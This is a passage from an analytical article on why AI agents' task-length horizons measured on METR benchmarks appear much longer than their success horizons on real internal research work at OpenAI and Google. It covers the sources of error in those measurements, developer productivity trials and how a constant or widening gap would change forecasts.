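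Multiplying these out gives benchmark horizons of about 8.8 hours for OpenAI's models and 6.2 hours for Google's. Naam estimated both from the Epoch Capabilities Index, not from METR measurements, using the rule that five more index points double the 80% horizon. That rule comes from the models METR has tested, and the longest 80% horizon on the chart he reproduces is four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview. If the index or the rule were off by five points at this level, the gap would be half or twice as large.

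Naam also finds that the *AI 2027* scenario overestimated real task lengths by a factor of more than 100. That figure combines two errors. The benchmark estimate is 33 times the figure for real work, and the scenario's figure is at least three times the benchmark estimate. Only the second error counts against the scenario as a forecast of benchmark results.

### What the companies counted

METR times people on set tasks, whereas OpenAI used requests its researchers had already given to coding agents. According to its September post, an "agentic classifier", an AI system that examines each case, judged whether the agent had succeeded. OpenAI sorted the tasks by the estimated time a human would need. It excluded cases with an uncertain outcome, and its monthly chart left out any point with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

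Leaving out uncertain cases could greatly distort the published success rate. If 40 of 100 tasks clearly succeeded, 40 clearly failed and 20 were uncertain, the published rate would be 50%, but the true rate could be from 40% to 60%. The classifier can also make mistakes. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) notes that work that looks finished can contain errors that take people substantial effort to correct. If the classifier missed such errors, the published rates would be too high and the real gap even larger than Naam's.

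The meaning of success also appears to have changed between OpenAI's two posts. September's rates included tasks on which a person had helped, and over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months had needed at least one intervention. In November, OpenAI reported how often agents completed tasks "on their own", so the two series can't be joined. Suppose agents succeeded on 60% of tasks under the September definition, with help on half of those. The rate under the November definition would be 30%, and a chart that switched definitions would show a drop even if performance hadn't changed. Naam's comparison of growth runs from June to October, a period that the November series covers by itself.

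According to Naam, Google has published data for only one period, so its results can't show whether the gap is growing. They are also not quite comparable with OpenAI's, because Naam raised the OpenAI figure to allow for bad requests and faulty tools. The safety report in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) finds no significant acceleration of the AI research process as a whole, and some automated components in which people remain involved. Those findings fit a short horizon, but METR estimates that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in pace, which suggests that companies may differ.

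### Objections to the comparison

Real requests can be ambiguous or impossible, whereas METR tries to make sure that a capable person could complete each of its tasks. Such requests lower an 80% horizon more than a 50% one. If a tenth of requests are impossible, a model has to complete 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. If more than a fifth are impossible, no model can reach 80% on any length of task, so every model's 80% horizon is zero. Kwa made the same point about benchmarks, where a 2% rate of broken tasks would make every model's 99% horizon zero. Naam's adjustment is therefore justified in principle, but its right size is hard to know unless a person checks a sample of the failures.

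Another objection is that the hours being compared may be for people with different levels of experience. METR's times are for newcomers to the code, while OpenAI's researchers mostly work on systems they know. METR found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. If the companies' estimates are for experienced insiders, adjusting for that difference would shrink the OpenAI gap from a factor of 33 to between 2 and 7, and the Google gap from 41 to between 2 and 8. Naam accepts that familiarity could account for a factor of up to ten, but argues that his gaps are larger.

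OpenAI describes its figure only as the time a human would take, so it is unclear how much of this correction applies. The correction also doesn't make AI more useful to an employer, because a company deciding whether an agent can replace an afternoon of an experienced engineer's work cares how long the work takes that engineer. The correction does show that METR's number and the companies' numbers can both be right, since they are based on different people's hours.

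The researchers also chose which tasks to delegate. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that part of the improvement since March may come from changes in those choices. Success varies widely by type of work. Agents completed 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve models to users. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) also reports success rates of 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building environments to train and test models.

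Suppose monitoring rises from 10% to 40% of delegated tasks and the rest is serving code. If the success rate on each type stays the same, the overall rate rises from 30% to 47%. Something like this may have happened, since OpenAI's September post listed technical help and monitoring among the uses of agents that had grown notably since January. But the post also reported that researchers were delegating higher-level work. If they hand over harder tasks as the agents get better, the success rate for tasks of a given length will understate the improvement. The published data don't show which effect was larger.

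### Tests of judgement

In its November 2026 update, METR added evaluation tasks that are more like the hard parts of research. One was the evaluation-design task, in which METR's staff found none of the models' designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people, according to Newsroom America, which drew on MIT Technology Review.

These results are evidence that skill at programming doesn't fully carry over to judgement. A plausible reason is that companies train models with reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and gets rewards for success. This works well when a computer can check the answer. It is much harder to apply to decisions such as which research direction to pursue, because it may take months to find out whether the decision was good.

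The models are improving at these tasks, however. METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on designing evaluations, while models from a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". If the bar is lower than real usefulness, this rating is compatible with the finding that no design was useful. Nobody can calculate a growth rate from two verbal grades, because there is no way to tell how far apart they are or whether the next step up will be harder. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

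METR has also tried a measure for open-ended work, the *expenditure horizon*, which doesn't need a pass mark. It is the budget at which an AI agent and a person produce the same improvement. The agent achieves more than the person on smaller budgets and less on larger ones. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become* describes a trial on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR interviewed two leading contributors and had an AI model estimate the effort behind past records. Both methods gave about 16 hours of work for each 1% gain in speed, or roughly $2,500 at an assumed wage of $150 an hour.

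Six models then tried to improve on a record from March 2026, with up to $10,000 for each run. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise. GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, whereas $10,000 of human work would be expected to gain about 4%. The estimated expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300, which pays for 22 hours of human work at the assumed wage. That is far longer than 16 minutes, but the two figures measure different things, since an agent can be good value for money on a project without finishing most of the tasks in it.

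The speedrun is closer to real research than most benchmarks. The contributors told METR that they spent most of their time on ideas that failed, and such work is rare in tasks with a known solution. But one contest can't represent all research, and METR considers the human cost very uncertain.

### Trials with developers

A success rate doesn't show how much time people save. Kwa notes that this also depends on the time they spend writing instructions, waiting, checking the results and redoing failed work. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of completing a two-hour task, and the person has to do the whole task after a failure. If instructing the agent and checking its work take 15 minutes, the expected time is:

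0.25 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.25 hours

An agent that saves 45 minutes on a two-hour task would save nothing if instructing it and checking its work took an hour, because the expected time would rise to two hours. Its benchmark result would be the same in both cases. For work where mistakes are serious or hard to spot, Kwa thinks an agent may need a success rate of at least 98% to be worth using.

METR's 2025 trial of AI tools is the best-known case in which benchmark results and practical effects diverged. Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 real tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI on. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. But *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains* reports that AI made them 19% slower. The 95% interval ran from 2%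 to 39% slower, so the size of the effect was uncertain.

The trial used models from early 2025, when the best time horizon was about an hour, so its results don't show how AI affects developers now. In February 2026, METR published an update on a larger follow-up. Developers who had also been in the first trial were 18% faster with AI, with an interval from 38% faster to 9% slower. Newly recruited developers were 4% faster, with an interval from 15% faster to 9% slower.

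Even those figures were probably too low, because developers had become reluctant to work without AI. Many held back tasks they didn't want to risk having to do without it, and some declined to take part, so the trial missed many of the tasks on which AI helped most. At OpenAI, selection may instead make the figures too high, if researchers mainly delegate tasks they expect an agent to handle.

In an internal OpenAI poll, 27 of 28 researchers said they would rather have the latest internal model than a mid-career engineer and a 2024 model, according to Infobae. This suggests that an agent with a short 80% horizon can still be very useful, particularly when a person can run several at once and discard the failures. But the developers in METR's first trial were wrong about whether AI had sped them up, so such opinions are weak evidence of how much time agents save.

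### A constant gap or a widening one

The gap's effect on long-range forecasts depends mainly on whether it is growing. If the real-work horizon always stays 33 times shorter than the benchmark horizon, both double at the same rate. A 33-fold gap is five doublings, so at METR's 131-day doubling time, forecasts based on benchmarks would be right about the pace but about 22 months early. Naam accepts the arithmetic and notes that even a 100-fold difference is only about seven doublings. His stronger claim is that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the benchmarks implied.

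Two pairs of figures from OpenAI's November post allow a rough check over a slightly longer period. Agents' success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on two-to-four-hour tasks, and from 13% to 35% on four-to-eight-hour tasks. The table gives the results of fitting METR's time-horizon curve to each month's pair of success rates, treating the two groups as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours. It also shows how the results change if some of the requests were impossible for anyone.

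| Impossible requests | 50% horizon, March to October | Doubling time | 80% horizon, March to October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51 to 133 minutes | 5 months | 13 to 16 minutes | 19 months |
| 10% | 60 to 181 minutes | 4.4 months | 15 to 26 minutes | 9 months |
| 20% | 72 to 248 minutes | 3.9 months | 19 to 44 minutes | 6 months |

On real work, the length of task that AI could complete at 50% success doubled roughly every 4.3 months, in line with METR's doubling time, but at 80% success it grew more slowly in every row. The same data can therefore support the benchmark forecast or count against it, depending on the success level. The two levels differ because success rates improved proportionally more on longer tasks, which flattened the curve of success rate against task length.

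The 80% column is much less reliable, because it extends the curve from tasks of several hours down to tasks of a few minutes. If October's success rates had been 45% and 36% instead of 46% and 35%, the unadjusted 80% horizon would have been 9 minutes. With 47% and 34%, it would have been 25 minutes. The match with Naam's 16 minutes is partly luck, since his figure includes an adjustment and the table's figure doesn't. Anyone with OpenAI's results for shorter tasks can estimate the 80% horizon more accurately.

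The table shows that the allowance for impossible requests affects the growth rate as well as the level. Naam writes that his overall conclusions hardly depend on his adjustment. He is right that there is a gap either way, because even 44 minutes is only a twelfth of his 8.8-hour benchmark estimate. His claim is less clearly right about whether the gap is widening, since the doubling time at 80% falls from 19 months to 6 as the allowance rises from zero to 20%.

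Naam's data also cover a short period. Epoch AI's index has been rising by 14 points a year, and OpenAI's internal version by 16.4. At those rates, under Naam's five-point rule, the benchmark horizon should double about once in four months. The case for a widening gap therefore rests on one expected doubling that did not appear at one company, while the mix of tasks delegated there was changing.

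There are good reasons to expect the gap either to stay constant or to widen. It would stay constant if unfamiliar code and vague instructions made every task harder by about the same factor for all models. But if companies keep training mainly on work that a computer can check, performance on such work could improve faster than performance on everything else. There is good evidence so far that the gap is large, but not enough to show that it is widening. A forecast depends heavily on which of these happens. An 80% horizon of 16 minutes would reach an eight-hour working day in 21 months if it doubled every 4.3 months, in just under four years if it doubled every 9 months, and in more than seven and a half years if it doubled every 19 months.

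To tell the two readings apart, a company could draw a random sample of real requests, save each one with the code and data it needs, and run every new model on the same set. Changes in what people delegate would then not affect the results. Since the saved tasks would go out of date and might leak into training data, the company would also need a fresh random sample every few months. People who don't know which model did the work should judge the results, mark the impossible requests and publish the share of uncertain cases. The company should also time both an insider and a skilled newcomer on a subset of the tasks, so that it can convert the hours to METR's scale.

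METR or another outside tester would have to run the same models on a benchmark at the same dates, and compare 80% horizons with 80% horizons and 50% with 50%. The tester would then plot the benchmark horizon divided by the real-work horizon on a logarithmic scale, where a flat line would mean a constant gap and a rising line a widening one. With 400 tasks of similar length, a success rate near 80% has a margin of error of about four percentage points either way. If the real-work horizon doubles every 9 months and the benchmark horizon every 4.3, the gap doubles about every eight months, so a convincing answer would probably need at least a year of results, preferably from more than one company.
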